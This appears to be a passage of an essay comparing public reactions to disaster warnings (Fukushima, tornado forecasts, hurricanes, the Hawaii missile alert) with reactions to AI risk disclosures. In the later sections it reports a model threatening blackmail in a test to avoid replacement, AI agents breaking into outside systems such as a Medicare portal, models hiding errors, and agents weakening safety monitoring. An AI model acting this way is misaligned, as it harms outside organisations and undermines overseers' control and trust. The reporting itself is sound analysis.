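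### Deaths from leaving

Moving people away from Fukushima killed far more of them than radiation has. At least 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant had died by the end of March, according to the parliamentary commission. Some had spent hours on buses without medical care. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that death rates at five nursing homes in nearby Minamisoma were 2.7 times as high after the evacuation as before.

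The larger and more familiar figure is about 2,300 "disaster-related deaths" in Fukushima prefecture, compared with about 1,600 directly from the earthquake and tsunami. Families apply to their municipality for a payment of up to 5 million yen, and a committee decides whether the disaster contributed to the death. Most of those who died were elderly. The count includes people who suffered from cold shelters or damaged hospitals, as well as evacuees, and committees applied different standards. Neighbouring Miyagi, which had no nuclear evacuation, recorded roughly one indirect death for every 11 direct ones. At that rate, Fukushima would have had about 140. The comparison is crude, but it suggests the nuclear accident was responsible for most of the 2,300.

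Fear also isolated people who had stayed. From 15 March the government told residents between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant to remain indoors, without saying for how long. Lorry drivers refused to deliver food and fuel to Minamisoma, and its mayor appealed for help in an online video.

Japan later shut down its other reactors, which raised the price of electricity. Matthew Neidell and colleagues compared winter deaths in cities where prices rose by different amounts, and estimated that higher heating costs caused about 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. The estimate assumes that the price rises, rather than other differences between the cities, explain the differences in deaths. If it is right, the shutdown did more harm than many disorderly crowds have done, even though it was carried out calmly and lawfully.

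### Alarm or confusion?

This record mostly suggests that late and contradictory information did more harm than alarming information. If alarming content were mainly to blame, people should have reacted worst where the facts were most frightening, and saying less should have helped. But the Greek abortions followed tiny doses and bad advice, and the shadow evacuation at Three Mile Island followed a small release and three days of contradictions. Pripyat's residents faced much greater danger and left calmly, though on a false promise that they would return. Soviet secrecy did not prevent harm from alarm, since it left foreign doctors guessing too.

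But confusion does not explain all of the fear. Surveys of Fukushima evacuees in the year after the accident found serious psychological distress in about 15% of adults, several times the normal share, and many kept worrying about radiation after detailed measurements were available. Some of that distress came from losing homes and jobs, but some people will remain afraid of an invisible danger however well officials explain it. These accidents also cannot show how the public would react to prompt, consistent and frightening news about a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because no government gave such news.

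The Fukushima deaths fit neither reading well. Frail patients left because officials ordered their removal, not because a news report had frightened them, and hospitals had no adequate plan for moving them. Withholding information from the public would not have saved them, but vehicles with medical staff might have, as might sheltering some of them where they were until help arrived.

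## What do storm warnings show about false alarms and forbidden words?

Governments warn people about storms far more often than about nuclear accidents, and most storm warnings prove true or false within hours or days. Researchers can so compare how people respond to many warnings, including false ones. For about fifty years, US forecasters were not allowed to use the word "tornado" in public forecasts, partly because their superiors feared panic.

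### The ban on "tornado"

In the 1880s, when the US Army Signal Corps issued the country's weather forecasts, one of its sergeants, John Finley, set out to predict tornadoes. Corfidi (1999), in *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center*, recounts that Finley organised more than 2,000 volunteer observers and used their reports to work out which weather patterns produced tornadoes. After 1886 a ban on the word "tornado" kept his predictions from the public. The chief signal officer believed that the fear caused by predicting tornadoes "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself". The civilian Weather Bureau, created in 1890, kept the ban.

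NOAA's *Our Stories*, an official history, mentions the limits of the observing network as another reason besides fear of panic, and tornado forecasts were indeed poor. Finley claimed that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts in 1884 were right, but nearly all of them were forecasts of no tornado. Someone who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times.

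Officials also worried about overreaction. In the 1890s J. I. Widmeyer, who ran the bureau's Oklahoma section, complained that people were "fleeing to caves and cellars whenever thunderstorms appeared". He thought the damp in storm shelters had killed more people than all the tornadoes in history. This is hard to believe, since a single tornado in St Louis had killed about 255 people in 1896. The forecast that morning had mentioned possible "destructive" local storms, but not tornadoes.

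The bureau lifted the ban in 1938. By then, weather balloons were giving forecasters routine measurements of the upper air. Its district offices still issued very few tornado forecasts during the 1940s because they felt the public would not understand them. They had some evidence for this. Corfidi notes that some communities had reacted "in near panic" to rumours of tornadoes. But people were reacting to rumours when official forecasts were rare.

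Two air force weather officers, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, finally changed the practice. On 20 March 1948 a tornado hit Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning, injured several people and caused more than $10 million of damage. The base's commanding general told Fawbush and Miller to find out whether such storms could be forecast. Five days later they saw similar conditions and predicted a second tornado. It struck that evening and caused $6 million of damage, but nobody was hurt, at least partly because of the preparations.

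The air force soon began forecasting tornadoes for its bases, and the Weather Bureau came under pressure to do the same for everyone else. In a July circular, *Statements Concerning Tornado Forecasting*, bureau head Reichelderfer (1950) told staff to stop saying they were not allowed to forecast tornadoes. "There is no regulation or order against the forecasting of tornadoes," he wrote. The ban had ended twelve years earlier, but some employees apparently still believed it was in force or used it as an excuse.

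In March 1952 word leaked that military bases in the South had been warned of a tornado outbreak but the public had not. The controversy and pressure from Congress led the Weather Bureau to set up its own forecasting unit. The unit's first public bulletin, on 17 March, was a false alarm: no tornado appeared in the area it named. Its second, four days later, correctly covered much of an outbreak that killed 204 people. Corfidi attributes the high toll partly to poor communications and poor disaster preparation.

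Forecasters also still feared alarming the public after the policy changed. According to an often repeated account, forecasters in Boston thought a tornado was possible on 9 June 1953 but left the word out of their forecast for this reason. A tornado killed 94 people in and around Worcester, Massachusetts, that afternoon.

Deaths from tornadoes have since fallen greatly, but forecasts explain only part of the decline. The meteorologists Harold Brooks and Charles Doswell estimated that tornadoes killed about 1.8 Americans per million each year until 1925, and about 0.12 per million by 2000. The decline began while the ban was still in force. Radio, telephones, better buildings and better medical care probably all contributed, and radar later gave people more time to take shelter. The evidence against the chief signal officer's prediction is clearer, because Americans have heard official tornado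 forecasts for more than seventy years, and fear of the forecasts has not come close to killing as many people as the tornadoes.

### Two evacuations in Texas

In September 1961 about half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana ahead of Hurricane Carla, which killed between 40 and 50 people. Auf der Heide cites research that found the departure calm and businesslike, although newspaper headlines described more than 100,000 people fleeing "in near panic". On Galveston Island, which lay in the storm's path, 70–80% of people stayed, even though most of them knew that the storm would cut them off from the mainland. Some later boasted of holding beach parties during the hurricane.

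Hurricane Rita threatened the same coast in September 2005, less than four weeks after Katrina had flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. Rita was one of the most intense storms ever measured in the Gulf of Mexico, and forecasters at first expected it to strike near Houston. Officials ordered people out of low-lying areas. Houston's mayor, Bill White, told residents that the time for waiting was over and reminded them of what had happened in New Orleans.

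An estimated 2.5 million to 3.7 million people left, at least five times as many as for Carla. Many lived too far inland for the sea to reach them, so this was another shadow evacuation, like the one at Three Mile Island. Traffic jams stretched for about 160 kilometres. Journeys that normally took a few hours lasted a day or more, petrol stations ran out of fuel, and drivers turned off their air conditioning to save petrol in temperatures close to 38°C. Texas had no plan ready for opening inbound motorway lanes to outbound traffic, and opened them only after the jams had formed. Rita then weakened and turned east, and Houston escaped serious damage.

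Texas authorities linked 139 deaths to Hurricane Rita, 73 of them before the storm arrived. Twenty-three were nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire near Dallas. Investigators traced the fire to a poorly lubricated wheel bearing, and the passengers' oxygen cylinders made it worse. Ten other people died from the hot weather. The National Hurricane Center attributed only seven deaths across all the affected states directly to the storm.

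Fear helps to explain why so many people left, and the recent pictures from New Orleans made that fear much stronger. It doesn't explain the faulty bearing, the lack of fuel or the closed lanes. The evacuation could become deadly without anyone behaving selfishly, because each extra car slowed all the others, even if its driver had sensible reasons to leave. Rita is therefore one of the best examples of overreaction, and a stronger argument for caution about alarming news than any stampede. Frail people were at particular risk, as in the evacuation of Fukushima.

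But saying less about Rita would also have kept the news from people in the areas most likely to flood. Inland residents mainly needed to be told to stay at home. When Hurricane Ike approached in 2008, officials in the Houston area ordered evacuations by postcode and told everyone else to "hunker down". Traffic moved much better, though thousands of people in Galveston ignored the order to leave. Better road planning and fading memories of Katrina may also have eased traffic.

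### The cry-wolf effect

After Rita, officials had reason to worry that people who had spent a day in traffic fleeing a storm that missed them would refuse to leave next time. The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after false alarms, gives officials a reason to withhold an uncertain alarm even if they expect nobody to panic. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible.

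Whether this happens with real storms is less certain. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports a study that Dow and Susan Cutter carried out after two hurricanes in 1996. The governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Bertha and then Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Cutter interviewed 271 residents of two South Carolina resorts outside large shops. Of these residents, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. Most of those who planned to stay at home next time thought their homes were safe enough, and few blamed false alarms.

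This is weaker evidence against the cry-wolf effect than it seems. Fran was the stronger storm, so even more people might have left if Bertha had not missed them. One false alarm is also a mild test. Dow also found a loss of credibility. Fewer than 2% of the people who said their next decision would depend on circumstances mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. Many relied on the Weather Channel to judge the danger for themselves. False alarms may therefore make people turn to other sources even if they still respond to danger.

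Tornado researchers have far more false alarms to study. They use the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by the predicted event. If forecasters issue 100 tornado warnings and no tornado occurs in the warned area and period for 75 of them, the ratio is 75%, which is about the US average.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from more than 20,000 American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences such as tornado strength. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher. The study didn't measure how people responded to warnings, so it can't confirm that people died because they had stopped heeding them. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also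 be more dangerous in ways the researchers could not measure.

*Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 127 Japanese municipalities hit by floods in 2018. Places with higher false alarm ratios had more deaths, injuries and property losses. This evidence is much weaker, because the published figures on warning accuracy covered only four prefectures and came from the 2018 floods themselves, so the researchers had to make several assumptions to estimate how accurate each municipality's warnings had been beforehand.

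Surveys can show people's actions more directly. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*) telephoned people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) ran four online surveys in the south-eastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. More recent Japanese surveys covered heavy rain (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*) and floods (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*). The table separates the actual false alarm ratio, taken from official records, from the perceived ratio, which is how often people believe warnings are false.

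| Study | People surveyed | Effect of a higher actual ratio | Effect of a higher perceived ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 | Less protective action | None found |
| Lim and colleagues | About 4,000 | None found | More protective action |
| Matsuda and colleagues | 419 | Not tested | None found |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 997 | Not tested | Less evacuation |

Trainor and colleagues found a fairly large effect. Their estimates imply that if a county's false alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher, a resident's odds of taking some protective action are about 18% lower. But only 11% of the people they tried to reach completed the interview, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

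### Why the studies disagree

People are poor judges of how often warnings turn out to be false alarms. Participants in Lim and colleagues' surveys estimated, on average, that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, when the actual figure was about 87%. Almost two-thirds of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). Both teams found that the actual false alarm ratio did not predict the perceived one, and Watanabe and colleagues found the same for floods. Kotani and colleagues describe an exception, an online survey by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues in tornado-prone parts of the United States, where people did perceive more false alarms in areas that had more. Respondents who perceived more false alarms had less trust in the National Weather Service, and those with less trust were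 less willing to act on future warnings.

One reason for the gap is that nobody announces when a tornado warning proves false. People also disagree about what "false alarm" means. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued. Others thought of siren tests or had no idea. If a tornado touches down in the next town, people may disagree about whether they had a false alarm or a lucky escape.

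This makes it puzzling that the actual ratio could affect behaviour. People may gradually respond less without keeping count, or they may copy neighbours who ignore the sirens. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in some other way that makes people less likely to take shelter.

Lim and colleagues may have missed an effect because false alarm rates varied little among their participants. About 30% lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and the average false alarm rate was close to that maximum. Their strangest result, that people who perceived more false alarms took more action, could mean that people who often take shelter remember more of the times they did so for nothing. The effort of responding also matters. Sheltering in a bathroom for twenty minutes during a tornado warning is much less trouble than leaving home for a hurricane.

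False alarms don't always annoy people. Lim and colleagues found that relief and gratitude rose most after a false alarm, while anger hardly changed. About 58% of participants said that a false alarm would make them more likely to follow future warnings, although 38% said that they would second-guess future warnings. In Japan, people who thought a high share of warnings were false alarms were less likely to evacuate, but this effect was weaker among those who felt positive about false alarms.

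Overall, the evidence suggests that the cry-wolf effect is real but usually modest, and that a single false alarm rarely destroys the value of later warnings. Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they then miss more real storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that American forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the number of false alarms and the amount of notice affect casualties about equally, so forecasters can't expect to save many lives by trading one for the other.

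### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told them to seek shelter immediately and added, "This is not a drill." An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it by mistake during an exercise. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce the mistake on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. According to the University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons*, a real missile would have left people perhaps 20 minutes to act.

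Few messages could be more alarming, and this one came from an official source that many people believed. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC official McGinnis (2018) told senators that the alert had caused "widespread panic". But survey research in *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) found that people looked for more information and watched what others were doing. Nautilus adds that neighbours conferred in their driveways and many people called their families because they thought they were about to die. Some began to doubt the message when they noticed they could not hear any air-raid sirens, and a few went to the beach to drink wine.

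These accounts come from volunteers recruited through social media and email, so they may not represent everyone. Some people ran for cover, but that isn't panic if it is the best thing to do when a missile is coming. The alert still did harm. Some participants described lasting symptoms of traumatic stress, and one man survived a heart attack that he had shortly after saying goodbye to his children.

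People's calls were also reasonable individually but harmful because so many people made them at once, like the trips that caused the traffic jams before Rita. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, from a council that works on emergency communications, says that many emergency calls did not get through. Overloaded mobile networks stopped officials from reaching one another, and the volume of calls to the emergency agency helped to delay the correction.

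The loss of trust seems to have been specific to missile warnings. Participants in DeYoung and colleagues' survey were more likely to trust future tsunami warnings than missile warnings, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. One said he could never trust the emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

In a more recent case in Hawaii, officials did not sound Maui's sirens during the 2023 wildfires, which killed about 100 people. Nautilus reports that this was partly because they feared residents would head into the hills, where they would be in greater danger. The fear had some basis, since people associate the sirens with tsunamis, when the usual advice is to go to higher ground. But the officials relied on phone alerts instead, and many people never received them.

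### Scoring warnings about AI

A tornado warning names a place and a time, so anyone can later check whether it was correct. Forecasters also issue enough of them to learn from their mistakes. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, the average participant's county had received about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Public warnings about dangerous AI capabilities are much rarer, and each may concern a different model and danger.

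We can learn little about the reliability of warnings from only a few of them. Suppose five warnings of an AI disaster are followed by no disaster. If the warnings were independent and equally likely to come true, each could still have had up to a 45% chance of being right, by the same reasoning that the Atomic Energy Commission's contractor applied to accident-free reactors. After 100 tornado warnings without a tornado, the limit would be about 3%. The record of AI warnings is therefore too short to settle the charge that AI companies cry wolf.

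It is also harder to tell whether an AI warning was false. A capability finding seldom predicts when someone will use the model to cause harm. If a developer reports that a model can break into hospital computers and no attack follows, the finding may have been wrong, attackers may have lacked access to the model, or hospitals may have repaired their systems because of the warning. The public could reasonably see all three as false alarms, although in the last case the warning worked. A developer can reduce the confusion by stating in advance what evidence would show that the finding was wrong.

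Carnation, Washington, a small town below a large dam, may be a better comparison than tornadoes. In July 2020 a siren and a recorded voice mistakenly told residents that the dam had failed. Nautilus reports that this was the first of eight false alarms in four years. One resident now says she would wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. These are anecdotes from one town, but as with an AI warning, residents had never experienced the disaster, and everyone knew when an alarm was false. People may forgive a missed forecast of a familiar storm more easily than repeated warnings of a catastrophe they have never seen.

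Missed alarms do harm too. Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran an online experiment, also described by Nautilus, in which participants received forecasts for ten simulated seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. People spent less when forecasts included many false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, people stopped trusting the "safe" ones and spent more on protection whatever the forecast was. Similarly, if people found out that a developer had kept quiet about real dangers, they could stop trusting its reports that a model is harmless.

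## How has the public reacted to alarming AI news so far?

AI developers have been announcing dangerous capabilities since 2019, and in the summer of 2026 they also began to admit that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. These disclosures are a mild test of the prediction that alarming news causes panic, because none of the incidents did nearly as much damage as a hurricane or a reactor accident. They also show why AI news sometimes comes late.

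### GPT-2 and the blackmail test

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, often convincingly. It published a research paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

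OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model but told newspapers about the danger and gave them samples, which led to headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Many researchers were more irritated than frightened. Some accused the company of seeking publicity, and others complained that they could not check its claims without the model. The delay also gave less protection than it seemed to, since in August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2's reputation as a false alarm is only partly fair, because OpenAI had called its decision an experiment, and machine-written spam did become common once better models existed.

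In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with a more unsettling 120-page safety report, which Goldman (2025) describes in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. In one test, the model worked for a fictional company and read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between manipulation and accepting replacement, but many headlines mentioned only the blackmail.

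Anthropic's candour drew a backlash on social media, mainly over another test, in which the model reported users to the authorities for behaviour it considered unethical. Critics said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. But Anthropic later announced that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. Much of that money came from businesses, so the growth is weak evidence of how ordinary people felt. It still suggests that a developer can publish an embarrassing test result without ruining its business.

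### Break-ins in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI confirmed its models' role to Hugging Face only about ten days after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement, one of which disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) named Modal Labs in New York as one of the other companies affected.

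The most visible reaction came from people in the AI industry, who responded to their alarm by pausing risky work and petitioning the government. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) dates the escape of OpenAI's models to just before the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced the company to pause training its models, and he discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

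Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

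The events of 2026 do not support Goldman's prediction that Anthropic's openness about blackmail would make other developers less forthcoming. OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days later, and two more companies followed. But these incidents had outside victims, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer would publish an embarrassing test result.

### Ninety-six days in Australia

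The longest delay concerned an Australian government website. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released in November.

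OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

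That was 96 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 more without telling Australia. The government took the last 13 to confirm the problem and prepare its announcement. The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because Services Australia did not know its website was vulnerable. The delay may have done little harm, since OpenAI's email said the company had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information, but nobody could have been sure of that in August.

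The breach was an unusually clear case of an AI system breaking into part of a national health service, and the political response was angry but orderly. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (Associated Press, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Albanese then called the company constructive and open, and said he wanted the benefits of AI while reducing its risks. OpenAI's strategy chief flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, although Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) noted Altman's absence. The government also set up a taskforce, and the breach gave it another reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

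OpenAI has since also disclosed less dramatic cases. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported six in mid-September, including cases of models hiding errors, that the company had released under a new framework for reporting misbehaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation for them.

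### Why the news came late

Governments delay AI findings too. Will Knight reported in Wired in August 2025 that the US standards agency, NIST, had never published a study of a red-teaming exercise it helped to organise in October 2024. In two days, researchers at a security conference found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for instance by spreading misinformation or leaking personal data. They also found shortcomings in the government's guidance for testing AI, so other testers could have learned from the study. Knight's sources said that the agency held back this study and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. Because the sources spoke anonymously, the motive is less certain than the fact that the study was not published.

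The table compares the delays whose causes are reasonably clear.

| News | Delay before the public learned | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None for the danger, about nine months for the full model | Fear of misuse |
| Blackmail test | None after the model's release | Not applicable |
| US red-teaming study | About ten months, and then only through a reporter | Reported fear of a political clash |
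| OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack | 12 days from the start of the attack | Unfinished investigation |
| Medicare breach | 96 days | Late detection, then slow notification |

Fear of public panic is not among these explanations, although it came up in the debate over the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. A company that feared panic might not admit it, so the table is weak evidence about private motives. But the documented causes are mostly mundane. OpenAI had not checked its old records, and its warning then went to a public inbox. The Australian emails do show some concern about public reaction, because government staff feared that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Wanting to control an announcement is normal in politics and has little to do with panic.

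Publicly traded companies also have to report to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents involving US-listed companies from a public database and searched each company's main reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, from the twelve months after the incident. They could identify only 4 of the incidents (1.3%) in those reports, and found a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, for 3 more. For another 278, they found only general language about AI risks, which matched both the technology and the kind of harm in just 84 cases.

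Most of the few incidents that companies reported had cost them a lot of money or brought formal legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to be reported than minor ones, but seven cases are too few to be sure.

Companies did not necessarily hide the other 300 incidents. The database relies on press coverage, so every incident in it was already public, and American law requires companies to report only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their result does not show that any company broke the rules. They also had to leave out private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies a looser standard to 1,901 incidents, counting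 a match if a company's filings mention the same type of risk at all. Even with risks sorted into just seven broad domains, 42% of the incidents had no match.

The likely explanation for these omissions is that companies seldom describe an AI failure to investors unless the law or a large loss forces them to. Fear of panic can't explain them, because leaving a failure out of a financial report doesn't calm people who have already read about it in the news. Developers may likewise keep quiet about unpublished findings because nothing forces them to disclose them, without considering how the public would react.

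### Widespread worry

Americans are worried about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). In a 32-country Ipsos survey, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

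It is less clear that alarming disclosures caused the worry. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The share more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT made the technology familiar. In June 2025, weeks after the headlines about blackmail, it was 50%. Concern may well have risen in the summer of 2026, but the autumn polls asked different questions from Pew's, so we can't measure the rise by comparing them.

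Meanwhile, people kept using AI. OpenAI counted 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October, and by late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI products. Usage is an imperfect measure of calm, since some people have to use AI at work and others may use it despite being frightened. But people who panicked about AI would probably stop using it, and there is no sign that many did.

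The most widely read AI warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after four months there and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning contained no new test result. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that month that it had drawn 142 million views on X. Anthropic's head of alignment science responded by agreeing that AI could kill humanity, and put the chance of this happening within a decade at over 10%.

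Politicians responded within a day or two, with political pressure rather than panic. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". This was a notable shift for Cruz, who had been one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in the race to develop AI. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to postpone its sale of shares until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

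Someone who favors withholding findings could reply that a calm political decision can still do great harm, as Japan's reactor shutdown may have done. A long halt to AI development might delay useful medicines, and it would be an overreaction if the danger turned out to be small. This objection is serious, but it depends on the public being wrong about the danger. A developer that hides a finding so that voters will not demand a halt makes the political decision for them, and it has an obvious interest in avoiding a halt.

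### Threats and violence

Protests in Washington, San Francisco and towns chosen for new data centres were becoming more common by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026). Most protests are peaceful, but a few people have threatened or attacked those they hold responsible for AI. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, which said it was committed to nonviolence.

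Two attacks on Altman's home followed in one week in April 2026. In one, a 20-year-old man allegedly travelled from Texas and threw a petrol bomb at the gate. Fortune (2026) reports that the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would make humanity extinct. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. According to court documents, he had planned to harm other AI executives, board members and investors. Some people on social media applauded the attack. Around the same time, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note.

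These attacks are the most serious harm in the record and deserve more weight than headlines or angry posts, but they were not panic. A man who writes a manifesto and crosses the country to reach what he fears is acting on a plan. The Indianapolis shooting appears to have been about a local building project rather than a developer's test findings.

The attacks on Altman's home came at about the time Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but it would be rash to blame that announcement. Predictions that AI might wipe out humanity, some of them from AI executives, had circulated for years, and keeping a test result secret would not have removed them from public debate. Still, a steady supply of frightening findings could make such predictions more convincing to someone already inclined to violence, and a developer should count this as a possible harm of disclosure. It can reduce the risk by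 protecting its staff and leaving individual testers' names out of its announcements. Altman did not argue for silence after the attacks. An April edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his admission that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

### Preparing for a revolt

AI companies expect a much stronger reaction if something goes badly wrong. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They considered the most likely event to be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. They expected the public to turn further against the companies and their leaders, and Democrats in Congress to move quickly to shut AI down. OpenAI confirmed it holds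 exercises on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Whether this is elite panic depends on what the executives fear and what they do about it. Elite panic starts from a fear that the public will panic, but the executives in Curi's account expect blame, hostile laws and perhaps a forced halt. An edition of *Behind the Curtain* did describe the laboratories as "in full panic", but it meant that they were worried about being unpopular and losing control of the politics. Public anger would be a reasonable response to a disaster that an AI company had caused, and a company would be foolish not to expect it.

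Planning for a disaster is also sensible in itself. Power companies rehearse blackouts and hospitals rehearse mass casualties, and people don't see this as panic. An AI company ought to know in advance who can shut down a dangerous system, whom to call, and what to tell people who can't reach their bank accounts. If OpenAI had rehearsed notifying a foreign government, its warning to Australia might not have gone to a public inbox.

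According to Curi, the companies' planning consists mainly of a race to educate members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians will pass after a catastrophe. That looks like ordinary lobbying, and it does more to protect the companies than the public. Curi's account relies largely on unnamed insiders, though, and the companies may have practical emergency plans that nobody described to her. On this evidence, the planning is partly prudent and partly self-protective, and calling it elite panic would go too far.

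A company's fear of a revolt would become elite panic if it led the company to hold back a warning that people could use. The temptation to do so is likely to grow as the feared event seems closer, and many of the insiders who spoke to Axios expected a major event within six to twelve months. If they are right, banks, hospitals and water companies need to hear about it in advance as much as Congress does.

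## Can news of an AI finding set off a financial run?

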